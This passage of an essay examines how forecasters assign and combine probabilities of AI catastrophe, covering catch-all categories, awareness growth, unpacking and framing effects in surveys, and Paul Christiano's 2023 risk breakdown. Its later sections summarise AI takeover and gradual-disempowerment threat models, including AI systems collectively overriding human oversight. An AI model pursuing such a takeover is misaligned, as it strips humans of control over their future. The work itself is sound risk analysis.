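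A catch-all category seems to make expansion impossible. The five scenarios, "other" and "no AI catastrophe" form a partition, so every future already belonged to one of the seven cells before anyone had heard of gradual disempowerment. De Canson defends this view in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* and treats all awareness growth as refinement. On this view, naming a new pathway raises the total probability of AI catastrophe only if some of the pathway's futures had been in the "no AI catastrophe" cell.

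The usual objection is that nobody can sensibly give a probability to things they have not thought of. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, go further and doubt that a catch-all is well defined for the person using it. "None of the above" makes sense only against a full set of possibilities, which that person doesn't have access to.

Survey respondents gave "other" the highest median probability of the six categories. But many of them had particular scenarios in mind, so that figure doesn't show how much probability they had reserved for the unknown. Suppose a forecaster gives "other" 4%, with three percentage points for dangers they could describe if asked and one for dangers they have never imagined. If gradual disempowerment is new to them, they can move only that one point from "other" to it without taking probability away from something else they still believe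 in.

### Where five percentage points could come from

Suppose a forecaster gives AI catastrophe a 20% chance and divides it roughly as the median respondent did. "Other" gets 20% of that, or 4%, and the slow scenario gets about 12% of it, or 2.4%. The remaining four scenarios must total 13.6%. This is somewhat more than the survey medians would suggest, because medians don't have to add up to 100% as one person's probabilities do. The forecaster then reads about gradual disempowerment and gives it 5%. Assume for now that this 5% doesn't overlap with whatever remains in the other categories.

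The table shows three ways to make room for it (all figures in percent).

| | Before | Taken from "slow" and "other" | Taken from safe futures | Taken from everything in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow scenario | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.28 |
| Other | 4 | 1.4 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Four remaining scenarios | 13.6 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 12.92 |
| Gradual disempowerment | not listed | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| No AI catastrophe | 80 | 80 | 75 | 76 |
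| **Total for AI catastrophe** | **20** | **20** | **25** | **24** |

If the forecaster decides that the slow scenario was gradual disempowerment under another name, all of its 2.4% moves to the new category, and the remaining 2.6% comes from "other". Some of the probability could also have come from influence-seeking AI, if the forecaster had counted Christiano's bloodless version there. The total stays at 20% in either case.

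Using the survey's median, "other" held only 4%, so it could not have supplied the whole 5%. With the mean of 25%, it would have held exactly 5%, but moving all of it would have left nothing for any other unlisted danger. That is hard to believe, because the category also contained failing infrastructure and several more ideas.

In the column where the probability comes from safe futures, every old category keeps its value and the total rises to 25%. The same thing happens whenever someone adds a number for a new pathway without changing an old estimate. This is correct if all the futures in the new pathway had previously counted as safe, but otherwise it counts some of them twice. A forecaster who takes a scenario out of "other" but leaves that category at 4% makes the same mistake, which is easy to miss because few people remember what they had included there.

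A rise from 20% to 25% can also come from a wider definition of catastrophe, which matters as much here as it did for Duvenaud's estimate of doom. If the forecaster always gave 5% to futures in which people end up comfortable but powerless, and only now counts them as catastrophes, the old total would also have been 25% under the new definition. Careful survey respondents should not have needed to widen their definition, because the survey's already included futures in which humanity survives but falls permanently and drastically short of its potential.

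How much risk a new pathway can add also depends on the respondent's original total. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, which Scott Alexander wrote before the full survey paper was public, reports that respondents' overall probabilities of AI catastrophe ranged from 0.1% to 100%, with a median of about 10%. For someone at the median, "other" and the slow scenario together account for only 3.2 percentage points of that 10%. If that person gives gradual disempowerment 5%, at least 1.8 points must come from the remaining scenarios or from futures previously counted as safe. The respondent at 100% counted no futures as safe, so any probability given to a new pathway was already in the total. For the respondent at 0.1%, almost all of the 5% would have to be new risk.

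### The proportional rule and the problem of the other tenant

The last column of the table follows a rule for awareness growth that Karni and Vierø proposed in *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010). When a new possibility appears, every old possibility loses the same fraction of its probability, here 5%, so the ratios between the old possibilities don't change. The slow scenario was 0.6 times as likely as "other" before (2.4 to 4), and it still is afterwards (2.28 to 3.8). The name comes from reversing ordinary Bayesian learning, in which a person rules out some possibilities and scales up the rest in proportion.

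Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice. Suppose the forecaster would rather have a ticket that pays £100 if AI causes a catastrophic war than one that pays £100 if the slow scenario happens. Discovering gradual disempowerment shouldn't reverse this preference, as long as both tickets pay the same amount if it occurs. If this holds for all such pairs of bets, and the standard assumptions of expected utility theory also hold, the ratios have to stay fixed.

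If the old total is r and the new pathway gets probability g, the new total is

r(1 − g) + g = r + g(1 − r).

With r at 20% and g at 5%, the total is 19% + 5%, or 24%. Of the new catastrophe's five percentage points, one comes from the old catastrophes and four come from safe futures, because safe futures held four fifths of the probability. The addition rule for two independent events of 20% and 5% gives the same total, but here there is no overlap. The total is below 25% because the old catastrophes have shrunk to 19% to make room for the new one.

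The rule doesn't determine g. Karni and Vierø state that their theory does not predict the probability of newly discovered events. The forecaster still has to judge that gradual disempowerment has a probability of 5% rather than 1% or 15%, and that judgement affects the total at least as much as the choice of rule.

Mahtani raises a more basic problem: the rule gives different answers depending on which of the old possibilities it is applied to. Suppose you are staying in a flat that Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. You hear someone singing in the shower and think it equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant, and you give a 20% chance to that person being the singer. It seems natural to lower Bob and the landlord equally, to 40% each. But the chance that the singer is a tenant then rises from 50% to 60%.

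Suppose someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then learn that some coins of this kind show Stonehenge instead, and you estimate a 20% chance that the coin will land with Stonehenge face up. The probability of heads should stay at 50%, while the probability of the lion should fall from 50% to 30%. Lowering heads and the lion to 40% each would be a mistake, because a new picture on the tails side doesn't make tails more likely.

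The two cases have an identical structure. In both, a broad possibility (a tenant, or tails) seemed to have only one form (Bob, or the lion), and then a second form turned out to be possible. If the proportional rule applied to every pair of old possibilities, Bob and "a tenant" would have to stay equally likely, which would leave no probability for another tenant. So someone has to choose which ratios to preserve, and Mahtani argues that no formal restriction on the rule can select the right ones in both cases.

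A forecaster who learns about gradual disempowerment has the same choice. The forecaster previously put safe futures at 80% and AI catastrophe at 20%, all of it in the categories already in use, and now gives gradual disempowerment 5%. If gradual disempowerment is like another tenant, the forecaster should preserve the ratio between safe futures and the old catastrophes. Those become 76% and 19%, and the total risk rises to 24%. If it is like another picture on the coin, the forecaster should preserve the ratio between safe futures and catastrophe as a whole. Safe futures stay at 80%, the old catastrophes fall to 15%, and the total risk remains 20%.

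Which comparison fits depends on where the 20% came from. In the coin case, your reason for believing the 50% has nothing to do with the pictures. A forecaster might likewise have reached 20% from general considerations, such as how hard it is to keep control of systems more capable than their makers, and only afterwards asked how the failure might happen. Thinking of another way it might happen doesn't affect those considerations. But if the forecaster reached 20% by listing possible disasters and adding up their probabilities, a disaster missing from the list was probably missing from the total too.

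The survey's question is closer to the coin case, because respondents assumed a catastrophe and then divided the probability among scenarios. Their estimates of the overall risk were separate. Many forecasters probably mix both methods, in which case the total should rise by less than the proportional rule implies, though it is hard to say by how much.

Mahtani's own proposal suggests a way to find out. People can have attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered, and these show in how surprised they would be. A first-time visitor to what looks like a shared flat would hardly be surprised to meet another tenant, while a close friend who had often stayed there would be astonished. The forecaster can try to imagine hearing, before reading about gradual disempowerment, that humanity had permanently lost its influence without any takeover. If that would have seemed like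 another form of a familiar danger, much of the 5% was probably already in the total. If it would have been a shock, more of it is likely to be new. Memory is a poor guide, since an idea often seems obvious once someone has explained it. An estimate written down at the time, with a note of what "other" included, would be much better evidence.

### New descriptions and new evidence

So far the forecaster has learned only that the new pathway is possible. Evidence about how likely it is can change the total, whether the pathway began as a refinement or an expansion.

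Suppose the forecaster who kept the total at 20%, with 5% for gradual disempowerment and 15% for other catastrophes, sees a large country hand its budget decisions to AI systems and later find that it cannot take them back. The forecaster thinks this was twice as likely to happen in a future that ends in gradual disempowerment as in any other. By Bayes' rule, the 5% is doubled to 10 and the other 95% is unchanged, so each share is now divided by 105. Gradual disempowerment rises to 10/105, or 9.5%, and the other catastrophes fall to 15/105, or 14.3%. The total rises from 20% to 23.8% without any double counting.

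Evidence can also lower the total. Suppose voters in several countries succeed in taking decisions back from AI systems, and this was half as likely in futures that end in gradual disempowerment as in other futures. The total then falls from 20% to 17.9%. For the forecaster who had expanded the list and started from 25%, the earlier evidence on its own would raise the total to 28.6%, and this evidence on its own would lower it to 23.1%.

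New descriptions often come with new evidence. Kulveit's paper names a pathway, but it also argues that governments look after their citizens partly because they need them. Someone who had never considered this might reasonably think that human influence is less secure than they had assumed, and raise their total. They might also raise their estimate for misuse, since a dictator with AI workers and soldiers would need less popular support. The proportional rule doesn't allow for this, because it keeps misuse in a fixed ratio to every other old scenario.

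Steele and Stefánsson base their own objection to the rule on cases of this kind. You see your partner go into your best friend's house after telling you they would be working late, and you conclude that the two are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. You have observed nothing new, but an affair now seems less likely relative to an innocent friendship. They think it would be artificial to split this into first noticing the possibility and then revising your beliefs, because nothing further happens to prompt the second step. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, does propose two stages. A person first works out how the new possibility relates to the old ones, and only then decides how probable each should be.

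Forecasters can follow the same order without settling the philosophical dispute. Before assigning a probability to gradual disempowerment, the forecaster in the example would decide which of its futures they had previously counted under the slow scenario, which under influence-seeking AI or "other", and which under "no AI catastrophe". If 3 of the 5 percentage points were already in the old catastrophe categories and 2 were in safe futures, the total is 22%. Anyone who disagrees with that total can ask why the forecaster had counted the futures behind those 2 points as safe.

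## Experiments in which splitting a question changes the answer

Sorting a new pathway's futures into the categories a forecaster used before only works if the old probabilities were reasonably stable. Psychologists have found since the 1970s that such estimates are often unstable. People give different probabilities to the same event depending on how finely it is divided, even when the division adds no new information.

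### Why a car fails to start

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published the best-known of these experiments in 1978. They used a fault tree, an engineering diagram of the ways a system can fail. Theirs covered the reasons a car might not start, with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine problems, and mischief or vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems". People imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and estimated how many belonged to each branch.

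Some college students saw a full tree of reasons a car might not start, and others saw versions with three of the named branches missing. Students whose tree had no ignition branch should have counted ignition faults under "all other problems", since those faults still stop a car from starting, but mostly they didn't.

| Branches removed | Their share in the full tree | "Other" in the full tree | What "other" should have become | What students gave it |
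|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system, ignition, mischief | 39.0 | 7.8 | 46.8 | 14.0 |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 53.3 | 7.8 | 61.1 | 22.7 |

In the first case, only 6.2 of the 39 missing points, about a sixth, went to "other", and in the second case a little over a quarter did. The rest went to the branches that were still listed. Experienced mechanics did better, but their "other" category still grew only about half as much as it should have. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two separate branches.

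In *Decision Making*, a later review of such research, Fischhoff reports that people who leave out options also tend not to notice how much they have left out. The review adds that experts seem to think like everyone else unless their work gives them prompt, unambiguous feedback. Mechanics get some, because they can see whether the car starts after a repair, but people forecasting a permanent loss of human control have had none.

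In the car experiment, the answers always added up to 100 failures, so leaving out a branch could only change how people divided those failures. Leaving out a scenario in the 2021 survey could likewise only change how respondents divided the probability, because they assumed that a catastrophe had happened. But if a list also includes "no catastrophe", people can assign some of the omitted scenario's probability to that option.

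Suppose a forecaster who sees the full list would give 12% to abrupt takeover, 5% to gradual disempowerment, 3% to other catastrophes and 80% to safe futures. Someone then removes gradual disempowerment from the list. If the forecaster behaves like the first group of students, about 0.8 of the 5 points move to "other". If takeover and safe futures share the remaining 4.2 points in proportion to their size, safe futures get almost 3.7 points. The total risk drops from 20% to about 16.3%. It rises again when someone puts gradual disempowerment back on the list, and in this example the rise corrects the earlier omission.

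### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general account of such results in *Support Theory* (1994). In ordinary probability theory, a probability belongs to an event. They proposed that people's judgments attach to descriptions of events instead, so two descriptions of one event can get different numbers. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability that A rather than B is true is

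P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s stands for support. If A can happen in two mutually exclusive ways, A₁ and A₂, the theory also assumes that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

The first inequality covers "unpacking", or replacing a general description with a list of its parts. The list seems at least as well supported as the general description. The second inequality allows for a further increase in total support when people judge the parts one at a time.

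Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on doctors. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 Stanford physicians and told them that she had only one condition. Half divided 100% between gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half also had appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease on their list. With the short list, physicians gave "none of the above" 50% on average. With the long list, they gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although these covered the same possibilities. They gave gastroenteritis 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

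In a second experiment, 52 physicians in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the chance of one outcome. The averages were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but the averages add up to 164%. When there were only two possible outcomes, the averages added up to 99%. Medical students put the man's chance of surviving his hospital stay at 78% on average, and a separate group put his chance of dying there at 21%.

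Double counting can't explain the heart attack result, because no patient can die in hospital and also live for ten years. The sum was too high because each physician compared one specific outcome with a vague "anything else". A forecaster who answers separate questions about gradual disempowerment and abrupt takeover could make the same error, even after defining the two outcomes so that they can't overlap.

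The formula shows how this could happen. If a forecaster gives "AI catastrophe" a support of 2 and "no AI catastrophe" a support of 8, the judged risk is 2/10, or 20%. If the forecaster instead judges "abrupt takeover or gradual disempowerment", assumed here to be the only two forms of catastrophe, and gives each a support of 1.5, the judged risk is 3/11, or 27.3%. If the forecaster judges each form separately against "anything else", but thinks only of safe futures as the alternative, each gets 1.5/9.5, or 15.8%, and the two sum to 31.6%.

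Unpacking the safe outcomes lowers the estimate. Suppose the question also lists ways things could go well, such as better alignment methods, political resistance or a slowdown in AI progress, and this raises the support for safe futures from 8 to 12. The risk is then 3/15, which is 20% again. Most writing about AI risk describes how things could go wrong in far more detail than how they could go right, and support theory predicts that this alone will push estimates up.

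Redelmeier and colleagues found that unpacking can affect decisions too. They asked medical students whether to order a head scan for a woman with a fever and a headache. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, 20% recommended the scan. When it also named four other possible diagnoses, including an infection inside the skull, 32% did.

### When more detail lowers the estimate

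Unpacking a category into untypical examples can lower its judged probability, as Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*. People gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" than to death from "a disease". The likely reason is that "a disease" makes people think of common killers such as heart disease and cancer, while the longer version makes them think about cirrhosis instead. Typical examples left the judgment roughly unchanged. Support theory in its original form can't explain either result, because under that theory listed examples should add to what people already had in mind.

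The variety of the examples in a question also affects the estimate. *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment* (Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai) reports four experiments with 1,115 participants. One question was about the probability that an Italian businessman would travel to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague, or some other European city", and another version replaced Budapest and Prague with Marseilles and Helsinki. Overall, people gave higher probabilities when the lists were more varied. In the first experiment, the estimates for a version with no examples fell between the other two. *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) describes six studies in which extra detail often made an event seem less likely, especially when people could easily have thought of the details themselves. Redden and Frederick attribute this to people finding the longer description harder to take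 in and treating that difficulty as a sign that the event is improbable.

Naming gradual disempowerment in a question could raise or lower estimates. A question about permanent loss of human control "through cultural drift, automated bureaucracy or any other route" might well get a lower answer than one that mentions no routes, if those examples draw attention away from the takeovers that most people would have pictured. A question that lists both a takeover and a slow decline might get a higher answer than one that lists three kinds of takeover. These predictions come from experiments on diseases and business trips, and AI forecasters might respond differently.

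### The pull towards equal shares

The number of possibilities a question suggests can also affect the answer. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich, in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003), compared two ways of asking about next week's weather. Asking how likely Sunday is to be hotter than every other day suggests two possibilities, that Sunday is the hottest day or that it isn't, and so a starting point of one half. Asking how likely it is that the hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven possibilities and a starting point of one seventh. Fox and Rottenstreich found that people's judgments lean towards the starting point the wording suggests.

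Fox and Robert Clemen studied the same tendency in professional risk analysis in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). They think people typically start by giving every listed option an equal share, then adjust towards what they actually believe, but not far enough. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, though even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. Fox and Clemen also argue that the usual explanations for the car results, such as listed causes coming to mind more easily, can't fully explain this bias. Ding and Feldman repeated several of the 2003 experiments with 603 Americans in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (2025). They mostly confirmed the original results but found weaker effects.

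One simple way to write this down is

answer = (1 − k) × belief + k × (1/n),

where n is the number of options and k is how much of the equal-shares starting point remains in the answer. Suppose a forecaster's real belief in an AI catastrophe is 10%, and k is a quarter. With two options, catastrophe or no catastrophe, the answer is 7.5% + 12.5%, or 20%. If the list divides catastrophe into takeover and gradual disempowerment, at 5% each, there are three options. Each form of catastrophe then gets about 12.1%, for a total of 24.2%. The forecaster's beliefs haven't changed, and the estimates contain no overlap. If the list instead divides the safe futures into three kinds and leaves catastrophe whole, the answer falls to 13.75%.

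The 2021 survey offered six options, so equal shares would be 16.7% each. Its near-equal medians are consistent with a pull toward equal shares, but individual answers varied widely, which limits how strong that pull can have been. For example, a quarter of respondents gave superintelligence 5% or less. Their k in the formula above can be at most 30%, because 30% of 16.7% is already 5%. The medians were probably close largely because respondents disagreed about which scenarios were likely.

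A weaker pull toward an even split across the options could still be there. The respondents were specialists, which should reduce it, but they had little confidence in their answers. The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the three scenarios involving misaligned AI, which also make up half of the six options. That may be a coincidence. A survey could test this by giving a random half of the respondents a list with those three scenarios merged into one, leaving four options. Someone who believed 50% but gave an even split a quarter of the weight (k = 0.25) would still say 50% with the long list, but about 44% with the short one.

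### Three wordings in the 2023 survey of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest survey relevant to this question, carried out in October 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Each participant got one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The questions differed in the cause they named, and one had a time limit.

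| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| "future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The first question covers extinction or disempowerment from AI advances by any route, including misuse by people, while the second covers only loss of control. The answer to the second should therefore be no higher, but its median was twice as high. Psychologists call this pattern the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific story more probable than a general statement that includes it. Adding a time limit also narrows a question, and in that case the share of people giving at least 10% did fall, as it should.

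Different people answered each question, so the survey can't show that any individual was inconsistent. Because Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, the groups should have held similar views on average, but chance could still have made them differ somewhat. The medians also exaggerate the difference between the groups. Many people answer questions like this in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from one to the other once about half the group gives 10% or more. In one group 47% did, and in the other 51%. With groups of this size, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten even if the wording made no difference. But Grace and colleagues had found the same two medians in 2022, with 149 and 162 respondents, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

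Some respondents may also have read the second question as asking how likely extinction or disempowerment would be *if* people couldn't control advanced AI. Someone who gave loss of control a 40% chance, and extinction or disempowerment a 10% chance if it happened, would then answer 10%. Their overall probability of extinction or disempowerment by that route would be only 4%, which is compatible with 5% for the broader question.

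The same survey also asked every participant to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". This allows a comparison within one set of people. The median for "extremely bad" was 5%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%. A larger share gave at least 10% on each of the three direct questions, even though "extremely bad" sounds at least as broad as extinction or disempowerment, and assuming such capable machines should if anything raise the risk. A pull towards equal shares would produce this result, since an equal share is 20% with five options and 50% with a yes-or-no choice. But some respondents may have put a comfortable, powerless humanity under "on balance bad", in which case the direct questions covered futures that "extremely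 bad" did not.

Wording had a much larger effect on the researchers' forecasts of when AI would overtake people. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but for every *occupation* it didn't reach 50% until 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap of almost 70 years. The occupation question followed several about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

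In another part of the survey, 1,345 participants rated how much concern each of 11 possible AI problems on a prepared list deserved. They could also add their own problems, but only 115 did. The list already included two that resemble parts of gradual disempowerment: automation that leaves most people economically powerless, and powerful AI systems with the wrong goals that reduce the role of humans in decisions. The ratings can't be turned into probabilities for the slow pathway, because concern depends on both how likely a problem is and how bad it would be.

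### Framing effects and corrected neglect

Suppose a forecaster's total risk rises from 20% to 24% after reading about gradual disempowerment. The medical experiments suggest two different explanations. The Stanford physicians with the short list may not have thought of appendicitis, or not seriously enough. If so, the longer list reminded physicians who saw it of something that belonged in their estimate, and their answer was probably better. The physicians in Tel Aviv, however, can't have forgotten that a heart attack patient might live for another five years. Naming one outcome made it stand out, and every group overestimated the frequency reported in the medical literature.

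The extra four points are more likely to correct a real omission if the forecaster had previously pictured only AI systems seizing power. Even then, the new estimate could be too high, because a detailed description reminds the forecaster of a pathway and also makes it unusually vivid.

Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to break up broad categories and compare possibilities described at the same level of detail. For AI risk, that would mean listing several ways people could keep or regain control alongside the ways they could lose it. If the total stays at 24%, one-sided description becomes a less likely explanation for the rise. The total could still depend on how many options are listed on each side, and there is no neutral number of options.

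Researchers could measure the size of the effect by randomly assigning forecasters to lists with or without gradual disempowerment, then asking those whose list omitted it what they had counted under "other". That would show how much of the rise came from people who had never considered the pathway, but not whether 20% or 24% was closer to the truth. Redelmeier and colleagues could compare the Tel Aviv physicians' estimates with the recorded survival of earlier patients, but no such record exists for civilizations that have built advanced AI.

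## Paul Christiano's 2023 estimates and the deadlines behind such numbers

In March 2023, Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) put Paul Christiano's estimate of AI risk at 10–20%. Seven weeks later, Fortune (2023) reported a podcast interview in which Christiano gave up to "a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI systems reach human level. The two figures are probably estimates of different things. Christiano, who had earlier led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, published a breakdown of his estimates in April 2023 after seeing people misread numbers from the podcast. Until then, one reader whose own estimate was 80–90% had thought Christiano's was closer to 20% than to 50%.

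The breakdown is a rough record of what Christiano believed in April 2023. He told readers to treat each number as having half a significant figure, since he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% the next. Only one of the numbers, the chance of a takeover by AI systems that humans build, had much to do with his own research.

### How Christiano's figures fit together

Christiano gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within the same ten years.

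The 22% combines 15% for a takeover by AI that humans build and 7% for a takeover by smarter AI that those systems build. The 20% combines 11% for deaths from a takeover and 9% for deaths from other causes, such as a more destructive war or terrorism. The 46% includes the whole 22% for takeover, the 9% for deaths from other causes, and another 15% for other irreversible mistakes during a period of very fast technological change. Christiano's examples of such mistakes are people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia, or making unwise commitments.

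Together the numbers imply five kinds of future that don't overlap.

| Future | Probability | In the 22%? | In the 20%? | In the 46%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over and most humans die within ten years | 11% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI takes over and most humans survive those ten years | 11% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Most humans die within ten years without a takeover | 9% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Humanity makes some other irreversible mistake | 15% | No | No | Yes |
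| None of these | 54% | No | No | No |

Adding 22%, 20% and 46% gives 88%, but this counts the futures in the top row three times and those in the next two rows twice. The 46% is already the total. The chance of a takeover or mass death is 22% plus 20%, minus the 11% they share, which is 31%. Adding the 22% for takeover to the 9% for mass death without a takeover gives the same answer, because those two outcomes don't overlap.

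It is less clear which futures the 46% covers than how it was calculated. Christiano used "most humans" to mean more than half, and humanity could recover from losing 60% of its population. He still counted all of the 9% as irreversible, and later explained that he had assumed, imprecisely, that the chance of most people dying in this way was close to the chance of extinction. If humanity recovered in a third of those futures, the total would be 43%. The other 54% also includes bad futures. A reader described a dictator whom AI keeps in power for a thousand years before people get another chance. That future is terrible but not irreversible, so it falls outside the 46%.

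The figures also take into account everything people will do to prevent disaster. When a reader asked about a world where nobody tries to avoid takeover, Christiano said his 15% for takeover by human-built AI would rise to about 50%. This estimate is unrelated to the 50% from the podcast.

### Where gradual disempowerment fits

Christiano's list doesn't include gradual disempowerment, although he had described a similar process in 2019. Most of it probably belongs under takeover, which he defines as an outcome in which AI systems that don't share our values govern the world. This definition doesn't require a fast or coordinated seizure of power. If people slowly hand the world's institutions to misaligned AI and never get them back, Christiano's definition counts that as a takeover, even though Kulveit and colleagues would call it gradual disempowerment.

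The 22% also includes erosion that leads to a sudden takeover. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a February 2023 talk, Christiano used "takeover" as shorthand for "total human disempowerment" and described the route to catastrophe he considered most likely. It starts with a world in which AI systems run factories and data centres, write most code, manage most investment firms and would do the fighting in a war. Few humans understand the most important domains, and they rely mostly on other AI systems to catch and correct AI misbehaviour. Christiano didn't think this was bad in itself. He expected even his optimistic futures to include a point at which AI systems acting together *could* take over, with catastrophe following if they wanted to. Adding a separate estimate for "takeover after a long period of dependence" to the 22% would therefore count his main scenario twice.

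Some gradual disempowerment could instead fall within the 15% for other irreversible mistakes. For example, AI systems might do what their owners ask while people bind themselves to arrangements that leave no human with any power. The systems may well share human values, so this isn't clearly a takeover, but it could be an unwise commitment. But the 15% can't serve as an estimate of gradual disempowerment, because it also covers dystopias in which a few humans keep all the power, and Christiano didn't divide it further.

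A reader might accept all of Christiano's numbers and then give gradual disempowerment a 5% probability. Perhaps three of those five percentage points cover futures in which misaligned systems end up governing, one covers a commitment nobody can undo, and one covers a future the reader had previously thought acceptable. Christiano's 46% already includes the first four points, so the total rises only to 47%. Adding all five would count those four twice and give 51%.

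### An estimate that avoids overlap through its wording

A blogger who reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gave a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. The reviewer gave about 8% to AI being used to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment "in other ways" in the near future. "Other" excludes anything already counted in the 2.6%, much as "additional" did for Critch, so the two estimates add up to about 10.6%.

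The 2.6% comes from multiplying five estimates, each of which assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed. The reviewer gave a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents, 30% that current training methods leave them catastrophically misaligned, and 30% that better methods don't solve the problem. They gave a 40% chance that people fail to shut the AI down after a near miss, in which it tries something terrible before it is strong enough to succeed. Finally, they gave an 80% chance that the AI is then able to kill or disempower everyone. The product is

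0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026.

The 2.6% is labeled as including gradual disempowerment by misaligned AI, but the calculation fits a sudden takeover better. The near-miss step lowers the figure from about 6.5% to 2.6%, and a slow loss of influence might not produce any near misses. If AI systems never attempt anything alarming, people have no particular moment at which to shut them down. A reader could reasonably count the slow cases under the 8% instead, but "AI will be used" suggests deliberate use by people, which is also an odd description of a slow drift that nobody planned. So the wording prevents double counting, but slow failure could still be missing from both numbers.

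The deadlines don't quite match either. The 8% covers "the near future", while the 2.6% has no stated time limit. If some of the misalignment risk comes later, the 10.6% total is neither the risk in the near future nor the risk over all time.

### Clocks that start with powerful AI

Christiano's breakdown can be misread in a similar way. It gives 22% for takeover and 11% for most humans dying because of one, but the 11% covers only deaths within ten years of powerful AI. A takeover that killed most people in year fifteen would count toward the 22% but not the 11%. Dividing 11 by 22 therefore gives only a minimum for the share of takeovers that kill most people. With a 3% chance of such later deaths, the share would be 14 out of 22, or 64%. Shortly after the breakdown appeared, *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* (Young, 2023) collected diagrams that readers had made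 of it. The maker of one such visualization later noticed that it suggested half of all takeovers kill most people.

A reader asked whether the takeovers also had to happen within the ten years. Christiano replied that almost all of the takeover probability fell within that period, but that his views weren't precise enough to separate the two cases. Given that reply, the 22% can be counted as part of the 46%, which has a ten-year limit.

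Christiano's ten-year window starts when powerful AI arrives, so his estimates are hard to compare with ones that use a calendar date. One commenter reported that Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, had put the probability of doom at about 12% and of extinction by 2050 at at least 9%. If extinction counts as doom, extinction by 2050 makes up at least three quarters of Buterin's probability of doom. The commenter thought this share was far too high, and pointed out that Christiano's comparable share could be at most 20 out of 46, or 43%. It is probably well below that, because the 20% is for the death of most humans, which may fall short of extinction, and because powerful AI may arrive too late to cause extinction by 2050. If it arrived in 2045 and humanity died out in 2054, the deaths would fall within Christiano's ten years but after 2050.

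Converting between a deadline counted from the arrival of powerful AI and a calendar deadline requires an estimate of when powerful AI will arrive. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that it arrives by 2090 and a 20% chance that it doesn't arrive before 2100. If they read Christiano's 46% as the risk given that powerful AI arrives, the risk by 2100 is 80% of 46%, or about 37%. Comparing Christiano's figure with Duvenaud's, which runs to 2100, would require a conversion like this even if the two men meant the same thing by a bad future.

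### Twenty-two forecasters and four versions of the question

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the clearest evidence of how much deadlines and definitions matter. The study, done for the Forecasting Research Institute, brought together 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned that it might. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, usually a year or two ahead, and the other two were specialists. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

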